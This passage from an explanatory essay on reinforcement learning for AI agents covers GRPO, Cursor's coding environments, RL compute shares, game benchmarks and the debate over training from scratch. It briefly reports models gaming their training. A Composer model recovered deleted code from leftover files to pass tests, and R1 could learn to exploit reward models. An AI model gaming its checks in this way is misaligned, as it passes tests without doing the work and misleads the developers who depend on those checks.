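4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each attempt $i$ a number called its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the correct answer. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

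For each question, the fourth step increases the value of

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ for an attempt with a positive advantage increases the total, but only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. This clipping prevents one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. The last term, $\beta D_i$, is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. OpenAI's Minecraft agents had a similar penalty, although DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

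Over 10,400 training steps, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final score is well above the average human entrant's. The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do.

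People supplied no worked solutions at this stage, which DeepSeek's researchers describe as "pure reinforcement learning", but the pretrained model could already solve some of the problems. If a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. A network with random weights would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. DeepSeek's researchers note that the pretraining data included so much mathematics and code that the model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have picked up some of its reasoning from them.

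R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was often hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and two stages of RL, with fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples between them. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, reward models scored how helpful and harmless the responses were. The team used these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them.

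### From mathematics problems to software environments

R1 learned mostly by answering questions, and it could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek's researchers had not used much RL on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. To train an agent, developers have to put the model in an environment where its actions have consequences, such as a folder of code that it can edit and run.

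Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described how it does this. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale RL. The next version, which Cursor presented in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, starts from the same pretrained Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. To create one kind of training task, an agent takes a working program with many tests and deletes a feature, leaving the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature. It reads files, edits code and observes the results, and the tests for the missing feature determine its reward.

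A single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, recovers and passes the tests, its final reward barely reflects the mistake. The same credit-assignment problem arose for DQN when a paddle movement led to a point much later. To address it, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the mistake occurred and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

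As the model improved, it solved most of its training tasks, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones, much as XLand's designers had done. Cursor created 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. The model sometimes found shortcuts, such as recovering deleted code from leftover files.

Building RL environments has become an industry. An environment for office work typically includes working copies of applications, a set of tasks, and verifiers, which may be automatic tests or written marking schemes. A supplier interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* said its experts had worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that laboratories outsource much of this work, including building copies of websites where models practise using a computer.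 Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind and Meta, now works mainly on RL.

Total spending on RL environments is uncertain. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year, though this does not show what the company spent. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that nobody has published a separate figure for RL environments.

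### How much of the computing power goes to RL?

RL's share of training has risen from almost nothing to about half or more in the few models whose makers have given figures.

| Model | What is public |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours (0.2%) went to all training after pretraining, including RL |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About as much spent on RL as on pretraining |
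| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | More computing power after pretraining than in the pretraining of its base model |

The first figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the second from a news summary, TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The third figure, from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, is the most recent disclosure of its kind for a widely used agent. Cursor had increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model.

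Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published the share for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. These models matter most to the older forecast, but outsiders can only guess how their training was divided.

Even a published figure for RL's share of training compute can mislead, because the share depends on whether it is measured in chip time or calculations. During RL, a model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. If the rates were 12.5% and 25%, a company that spent half of its training chip time on RL would do only a third of its training calculations there.

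Two studies from 2026 looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* analyses a much simpler mathematical system, in which the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. In both studies, pretraining gets the largest share. Neither result transfers safely to models thousands of times larger, and a company that already has a pretrained model may do well to devote a lot of compute to RL, since it doesn't need to repeat pretraining.

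RL's share of training budgets can't keep growing as quickly as it has. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on RL can increase that amount tenfold by spending 9% more overall, but once RL takes up half the budget, the same increase requires spending 450% more. The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks the returns are poor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's results that RL needs 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little public data on this and that RL has probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied.

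Computing power is also weak evidence of what RL adds to an agent's abilities. R1-Zero is better evidence, because the same network's scores on the same test are available from before and after RL. RL produced most of the final score on competition mathematics, but it built on a model that had already learned a great deal of mathematics.

### What came from game research

GRPO is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI used it to train its Dota 2 agents. PPO includes a second network that, like DQN, estimates future reward. DeepSeek replaced that network with the group's average reward because the network would have been about as large as the language model, and because it is hard to predict from a partial solution whether the answer will be right.

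Reward models have a similar history. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare short clips of agents playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots, then trained a network to predict which clip people would prefer. Developers later used the same idea to make language models more helpful. Making rewarded actions more likely is a general approach decades older than either method, so language-model developers might have arrived at something similar without the game-playing agents.

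Some of the researchers made the same move. Schulman also helped create OpenAI Gym. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes him as one of three researchers discussing work on the most advanced models. Andrej Karpathy and Shunyu Yao, whose doubts about the game era came up earlier, worked on language models too. These careers show one direct way ideas could have passed from game research to language models, though they are too few to show how most of the field moved.

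The clearest inheritance from game-playing agents is the set-up of an environment, a task and an automatic score. An RL environment for programming has the same parts as an Atari game in Gym, with test results in place of points. There are also now shared collections of environments, such as the hub discussed in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. OpenAI's Universe included browser tasks as early as 2016, so its designers foresaw the type of environment better than the agents that would learn in it.

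Two central features of the older agents did not carry over. Developers no longer start from random weights, and agents no longer observe and act mainly through a screen and joystick. A coding agent mostly reads text and writes commands. Agents that use a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard are a partial exception and come close to what Universe proposed.

Robotics may now follow the same path as language models. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot developers to pretrain on large amounts of demonstration data and then apply RL in conventional simulators. If so, agents would again train in simulated physical worlds, but they would already know a lot when they started.

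### General models in Pokémon

Games have also become a test for models not designed to play them. In Pokémon Red and Blue, two versions of the same 1990s role-playing game, the player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles and fights turn-based battles. The game waits for each button press, so a slow model is at no disadvantage.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red a year later, as *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* recounts. Each model had a harness, software that gave it information and tools in addition to the screen. Gemini's harness was more helpful at first, but Gemini later finished the game with weaker harnesses, including one comparable to Claude's.

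The earlier Claude models failed in ways that few children would. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 reasoning steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. It spent another 112,000 in a mansion, unable to work out which switches opened which barriers. It then reached a cave where the player has to push boulders onto switches, but it could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, then stalled there for months because it either did not see the switches or dismissed them as decoration. Opus 4.7 recognised them and finished the game.

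The harness changed between these runs. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and press more buttons in one turn, but it no longer had a second copy of Claude reviewing its decisions. Nobody has tested the older models with the new harness, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model itself improved.

A later model, Fable 5, needed much less help. The video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows it completing the game, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. The blogger qingze repeated the experiment up to the first of the game's eight badges and read the model's reasoning. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that the model wrote down where to go and which item to collect 141 turns before the game mentioned it. The model had evidently learned this from walkthroughs on the web.

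Walkthroughs help a model reach its first reward, which is where agents trained from scratch fail. Pokémon therefore shows clearly what pretraining provides, but it is a poor test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a better test of that. It has 135 small turn-based games with abstract graphics and no instructions, so the player must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

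| Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features, September 2026 | 99.9% |

The spring scores come from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and the rest come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness.

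Astra also learned quickly. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and on average it used about half as many. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to move coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them.

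Universe's designers had hoped for this kind of quick learning. DQN needed millions of frames and continual weight updates to learn one Atari game, whereas Astra worked out new games within a single session while its weights stayed fixed. Astra's training may have included similar puzzles, but the test games were not public, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general AI, and warns that its games, unlike the real world, are fully predictable and have fixed goals.

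### Is special training for games still necessary?

A general model no longer needs special training just to finish a slow game. It can now complete a long role-playing game or learn the rules of a new puzzle by itself.

In competitive Pokémon, however, language models have trailed specialist networks. Two players choose moves at the same time without seeing each other's full team, and a walkthrough is of little use against a skilled opponent. The specialist networks in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) learned from more than a decade of recorded human battles, then from battles against themselves, and beat an agent based on a language model. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025), a competition with more than 100 teams, also showed considerable gaps between language models, RL specialists and the best human players. These results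 predate Astra and Fable 5, which might do much better.

Fast 3D games are the strongest case for special training. Unadapted Gemini models completed only a few per cent of SIMA's tasks in 2025 because they failed at quick, precise movements, which neither Pokémon nor ARC-AGI-3 requires. Fable 5.2's results with simulated robots suggest that general models are improving at physical control, but a robot simulator can be paused while a model chooses its next action, and a commercial game usually keeps running. A large model may choose the right action too late, so small, fast models trained on play, such as SIMA 2, remain useful. Testing the latest general models on SIMA's tasks, both at full speed and with the game paused between moves, would show how much of the remaining gap is due to speed and how much to skill.

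## Could training from scratch still produce general AI?

Training from scratch could still produce general AI, but no agent trained this way can yet handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as the best pretrained agents. Some prominent researchers still expect it to succeed. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks language models are a poor starting point because they learn by imitating people. David Silver, his former student, has left DeepMind and started a company to train agents without human data.

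### Sutton's premises and the replies

Sutton made his case in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he credited to John McCarthy. He did not count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on which token comes next. Patel replied that a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton allowed that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but said the physical world is different because an agent has to learn from experience what its actions do there.

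This premise counts against models that have only been pretrained. Coding agents and robots trained with RL after pretraining get both the goal and the feedback that Sutton asks for.

Sutton also argues that knowledge has to be testable. An agent that predicts what will happen can compare its prediction with the result. A language model in a conversation gets no signal about whether it said the right thing, and even a surprising reply doesn't change its weights. Sutton therefore rejects the idea that pretraining gives an agent a useful prior. He says a prior is an initial belief about what is true, while imitation only shows what a person did.

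A good reply to this is that RL built successfully on pretraining in the experiments with OpenAI's Minecraft agents and DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whether or not pretraining meets Sutton's definition of a prior.

His complaint about fixed weights is harder to answer. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of new games without changing its weights. A LessWrong discussion, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton*, also includes the reply that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not. But notes and a long context may not be enough for every kind of learning. Khurram Javed, Sutton's business partner, gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. It is hard to see how written notes could replace that kind of practice.

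Sutton also argues that animals don't learn by imitation. Babies wave their arms and make sounds without anyone showing them which muscles to move, and squirrels learn about the world without being taught. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. Karpathy has replied that animals get their starting point from evolution, which does a job similar to pretraining. Even if Sutton is right that animals develop intelligence without much imitation, it doesn't follow that imitation is a bad way to begin building a machine.

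Sutton's last premise comes from his 2019 essay. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods that use growing computing power, such as search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton expects this to happen to language models too, because the internet contains a limited amount of text and an agent can always gather more experience. Patel replied that people who favour language models also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience, but want to begin with a language model. Sutton admitted that nothing in principle rules this out, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers become attached to the human knowledge.

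### How much did removing human games help in Go?

Go is the best-known case in which a program improved after its designers removed human data. The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned purely from self-play. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, an investor in Silver's company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this change raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000.

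Most of that gain had other causes. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper also reports the rating of AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero but started from human games and used some hand-designed inputs.

| Program | Started from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

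About three quarters of the improvement came while the program still started from human games. Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11, so the human knowledge probably held Master back. This supports Sutton's claim that a human starting point can eventually limit a system, although Go suits self-play unusually well.

### What Oak Lab wants to build

Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab in Toronto to build agents that never stop learning. Both previously worked at Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base their plan on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. An agent can only roughly approximate the world, so it has to keep adjusting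 its approximation to the part of the world it is in.

Current networks are bad at this. If a developer updates a model on one new example at a time, it tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Oak Lab's first remedy is to give each weight $w_i$ its own step size $\alpha_i$, which controls how much the weight changes:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i-\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

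Here $L$ is the error on the new example. Suppose the derivative is 2 for each of two weights. A step size of 0.1 changes the first weight by 0.2, while a step size of 0.0001 changes the second by only 0.0002, so any knowledge that depends on the second weight is nearly untouched. The agent would learn the step sizes too. The second remedy, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network keeps enough variety to go on learning.

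The agent would also form its own abstractions. According to *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Sutton, the agent constructs a feature, sets itself a subtask based on it, learns to complete the subtask, learns a model of what completing it leads to, and plans with that model. For example, a robot might notice whether a door is open, practise opening doors, learn that an open door leads to another room, and use this to plan a route through a building.

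Oak Lab accepts more human data than Sutton's criticism of language models suggests. Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but he objects to stopping the learning afterwards. He thinks Oak Lab's algorithms would require a new foundation model trained from random weights, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. That model could still learn from human text. If it became the first general AI, the older forecast would be right that continual learning by an agent leads to general AI, but wrong that the agent would start without human knowledge.

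Sutton also told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as a "small, crucial part". This is close to LeCun's old point that reward carries little information. Sutton's view also answers a common objection to RL, that an agent cannot learn everything it needs to know about a new job from a single number.

So far, Oak Lab has mostly a research plan. Sutton acknowledges that the field has few automatic ways to make what is learned in one situation help in another. Javed expects performance to get worse before it gets better, because the new methods will not match today's models at first. If he is right, outsiders would learn little from poor early results about whether the plan is working.

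### From the "era of experience" to no human data at all

Silver and Sutton made a more moderate case together in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They predict that agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the human data used today. Such agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and would act directly on computers and laboratory equipment. They could also plan in ways that do not imitate human reasoning.

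Silver and Sutton would reward agents for the results of their actions. At present, an expert often judges an agent's advice before anyone has tried it, so the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A health assistant, for example, would instead learn from changes in a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to fit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct that network over time. Silver and Sutton think a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

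In the paper, Silver and Sutton accept human data as a starting point. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through RL. They also cite DeepSeek's reasoning work, which began with a pretrained language model. They acknowledge that game-playing agents never moved beyond simulations with clear rewards to the open-ended real world, and that human data gave language models much greater breadth.

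According to a footnote in the paper, an RL algorithm may adapt by changing a network's weights or by using feedback in its context. By this broad definition of learning, a language model that works out a new game with fixed weights is already learning from experience. Sutton now puts much more emphasis on changing the weights.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a stricter plan. Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that will use no pretraining or imitation and will discover everything from basic movement to new science through its own experience. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel", a shortcut that will run out. He plans to put agents in simulations where they learn to achieve goals and work together, but gives few details about what the simulations will contain.

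This forecast is almost the same as the older one. The company has the money and staff to test it seriously. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of its six new senior staff came from DeepMind, including three who had worked on AlphaStar. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had no product in June, and it does not appear to have published any results since.

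Silver illustrates the limits of language models with a thought experiment. He says that a model trained when everyone believed the Earth was flat would have kept that error unless it could interact with the world. This is a good argument for letting models run experiments, but not against pretraining them first, because a model pretrained only on flat-earth texts could still measure shadows in two cities and correct the error.

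Silver and Sutton now disagree about simulations. Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the real world. When Huang pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep finding and fixing the simulation's errors. Javed thinks agents should learn from simulators, but only ones they build from their own experience.

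Training from scratch would be slow in the real world and limited in simulation. DeepMind's XLand agents each trained for 200 billion steps, and a single robot acting 20 times a second would take over 300 years to gather that much experience. Many robots could share the work, and Sutton points out that developers could copy a trained agent, but the first agent would still need a great deal of practice. Simulations run much faster, but they contain only what people or learned models put into them. An agent trained in a simulation without human text would also have to learn a human language from people before it could follow ordinary instructions.

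### Byrnes and LeCun expect different replacements

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, bases his forecast on the brain. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) and earlier essays, he argues that most of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life, while older structures such as the hypothalamus supply inborn drives that work like rewards. He regards this as a form of RL in which the brain learns a model of the world and plans with it.

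Byrnes's main evidence that this kind of learning can go further than imitation is that people invented language, farming and science without an earlier civilisation's data to copy. He expects language models to stall before they can do something comparable, and expects researchers to eventually discover a learning algorithm like the brain's. He thinks that algorithm would be so much more efficient that AI based on it could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research or computing power. He considers this dangerous because people would have little time to prepare.

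The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. The brain does not show when people will find such an algorithm, or that language models will stall first. The forecast is also hard to check in advance, because Byrnes expects brain-like systems to look unimpressive until shortly before they succeed, and his critics also expect them to look unimpressive.

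LeCun agrees that language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he doesn't want to replace them with RL. He left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to develop world models. His models learn from video, but instead of generating pictures as Genie does, they predict a compressed description of what will happen, which leaves out details such as the movement of individual leaves.

An agent can then use the model to plan. It describes the current scene as $s$ and the desired one as $g$, and looks for the actions that bring the predicted result $\hat{s}$ closest to the goal:

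$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_H}\ \big\|\hat{s}(s,a_1,\ldots,a_H)-g\big\|$$

$H$ is the number of actions it looks ahead. In his talks, LeCun has advised researchers to use RL only when a plan does not produce the predicted result, to correct the world model or the estimate of how good an outcome is.

Meta tested this approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with no task-specific training or reward. The tasks were short and simple, and the team specified the goals with pictures. If LeCun's approach did lead to general AI, that result would count against the older forecast, because the agent would have learned mostly from recordings and very little from reward.

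### What agents have learned without human data

The best results without human data show that reinforcement learning can produce great skill and that one learning method can work on many tasks, but they do not yet include a single agent with broad abilities.

AlphaZero is still the main precedent for training from scratch, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each of its three board games. It played 44 million games of chess against itself, 24 million of shogi and 140 million of Go. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000.

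DreamerV3, which *Nature* published in 2025, was tested on more varied tasks. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, but trained a new agent for each one. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 agents reliably found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. OpenAI's VPT agents had used over 100 times as much play in their RL stage, after pretraining on video.

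This result shows that an agent does not always need human recordings to find rare rewards, but the task was easier than VPT's. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, whereas VPT had to move a mouse around the menus. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break much faster, so the agent didn't have to hold down the attack button for long. DreamerV3 also received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. The later Dreamer 4 used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, but learned to use them from recordings of people playing.

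DiscoRL removes a different kind of human input. Researchers normally write the rule that tells an agent how to learn from its experience, such as DQN's formula for updating its estimates. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind had a second network learn this rule. The network looks at an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and decides how its policy and predictions should change. Many agents learn with the rule in many games, and training adjusts the rule's own weights $\eta$ to increase

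$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{game}}\Big[J\big(\theta_{\eta}\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta_\eta$ stands for the weights of an agent that has learned with rule $\eta$, and $J$ is the reward that agent earns.

The learning rule that Oh and colleagues found on 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games. It also worked well in games that weren't used to discover it, and a version developed on 103 environments did better still. Finding the Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Skills did not carry over between games, so each new agent still had to learn its game from random weights. Silver was one of Oh's co-authors, and Kahn reports that Oh now runs RL at Ineffable Intelligence.

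| System | What was general | Experience used |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | One method for three board games | 24 million to 140 million games each |
| DreamerV3 | One method and one set of settings for over 150 tasks | 100 million steps for Minecraft |
| DiscoRL | One learned rule for many kinds of game | 34 billion steps to find the Atari rule |

DeepMind's XLand work comes closer to a single general agent. In 2023, its AdA agent learned new tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people. AdA was trained in a later version of XLand without human data. But all of those tasks took place in the same kind of simulated world, and nothing suggests that AdA could edit a program or control a real robot.

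### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The most convincing evidence for the older forecast would be one agent, trained without human text, images or recordings, that matched the best pretrained agents on unrelated tasks, such as an unfamiliar 3D game, a programming problem and a job for a real robot. Someone other than the developer should choose the tasks after training has finished, and all the agents should have the same controls and the same amount of practice. The developer would also have to disclose how much human knowledge went into its training simulations, since a world full of realistic tools and working computers could teach an agent a lot about people.

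The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so an agent doesn't need to know any human language to play them. No agent trained from scratch appears to have come close to GPT-6 Astra's scores there. If one did so without practising on similar puzzles, it would show that the ability to work out an unfamiliar game does not depend on human data.

Smaller experiments could test Silver's claim that human data eventually holds an agent back. Researchers could give the same amount of RL to two copies of a network, one pretrained and one with random weights, then repeat the comparison with increasing amounts of RL. The pretrained copy would almost certainly lead at first. If the other overtook it in areas as different as programming and robotics, the pattern from Go would look general. If the gap stayed the same or grew, human data would look more like a lasting advantage than a temporary one.

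Developers could test Sutton's criticism over a longer period by leaving a pretrained agent in one job for a year, updating its weights as it worked, and checking whether it learned the job without losing its other abilities. Success would remove his main practical objection to starting with a language model. If every attempt failed, and an agent built on Oak Lab's methods succeeded, developers would have a strong reason to train their next foundation models differently from the beginning.

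## How should the older forecast be scored?

The older forecast was right that the most general AI systems would be agents, but so far it has been wrong that they would learn from scratch. Its claims about reward and simulations are harder to score because both look false if read strictly and probably true if read generously.

### The four claims, one at a time

The scores below are for the most general systems of late 2026, language-model agents such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The strict reading follows the literal wording of the forecast made by researchers in the 2010s, and the lenient one interprets unclear points in their favor.

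| Claim | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be an agent | True: it pursues goals over many steps, in settings that respond to it | True: it takes in observations and produces outputs, as even a chatbot does | The best systems complete freelance projects and work out unfamiliar games by playing them |
| It will learn chiefly from reward | False: most of its abilities do not come from reward | Probably true: it would fail at most long tasks without reward-based training | Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, and RL greatly improves how well the model uses it |
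| It will start from scratch | False: it learns from human text, images and recordings | False: human data is far more than a small head start | Every leading agent starts from a pretrained model, and no agent trained without human data has a comparable range |
| It will train in games and simulations | False: most of its practice is not in games or simulated physical worlds | Probably true: it practises in copies of websites and in folders of code with automatic tests | Developers spend heavily on such environments but publish little about the mix |

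Acting adds a great deal to what these models can do, which supports the first verdict. They were predictors before they were agents, and they can answer most questions in a single reply. But a model can't deliver a large working program without running it and fixing what breaks, and nobody can solve an ARC-AGI-3 game without trying moves to see their effects.

The verdict on reward turns on what counts as a new ability. Nathan Lambert, in the lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, lists it as an open question whether RL discovers new capabilities or brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers investigate this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate is

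$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in four of 16 attempts. Its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@4 is about 73%. If RL then raised its pass@1 to 73%, the model would be more reliable, but it would do no better in one attempt than it previously did in four. On the strict reading, the model already had the ability before RL.

In a long task, though, reliability can determine whether an agent succeeds. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 99% goes from completing about 1% of 20-step tasks to completing 82%. RL can therefore enable a model to complete a long task even if it teaches the model no new steps. That justifies the lenient verdict, although "it needs reward" is a weaker claim than "it learns chiefly from reward".

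*RL in Name Only* raises a more basic objection, that training models such as DeepSeek-R1 hardly needs RL. RL theory describes an agent's situation as a state that changes when the agent acts. In the usual set-up for language models, the state is just the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. The paper argues that this and other assumptions make the problem degenerate. The objection is fair for a model solving a mathematics problem, since nothing outside the model responds until the end. It applies less to a coding agent, which has to deal with error messages and test results that it did not write.

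The lenient reading of "from scratch" follows Silver and Sutton's hope that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning. Current practice is far from that. For example, Lambert reports that Xiaomi pretrained MiMo, which has only seven billion parameters, on data mixtures totalling 25 trillion tokens.

For simulations, the lenient reading has better support, because the browser tasks in OpenAI's Universe set the precedent in 2016.

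### What if the first general AI does not exist yet?

These verdicts assume that today's agents count as general AI. There is a good case that they do under Silver and colleagues' 2021 definition, which requires flexibility across varied goals. Silver's 2016 slides use a stricter standard, a single agent that can solve any task a human can. No system meets that standard. Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the human professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

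With the higher bar, all four claims are undecided again. The claim about agents is the most likely to hold, since a system that could do any human job would have to act and adjust over weeks or months. The claim about reward could also prove more accurate than it looks now. RL already makes up a much larger share of training than it did in 2024, and agents that learned on the job for years might get most of their knowledge from experience.

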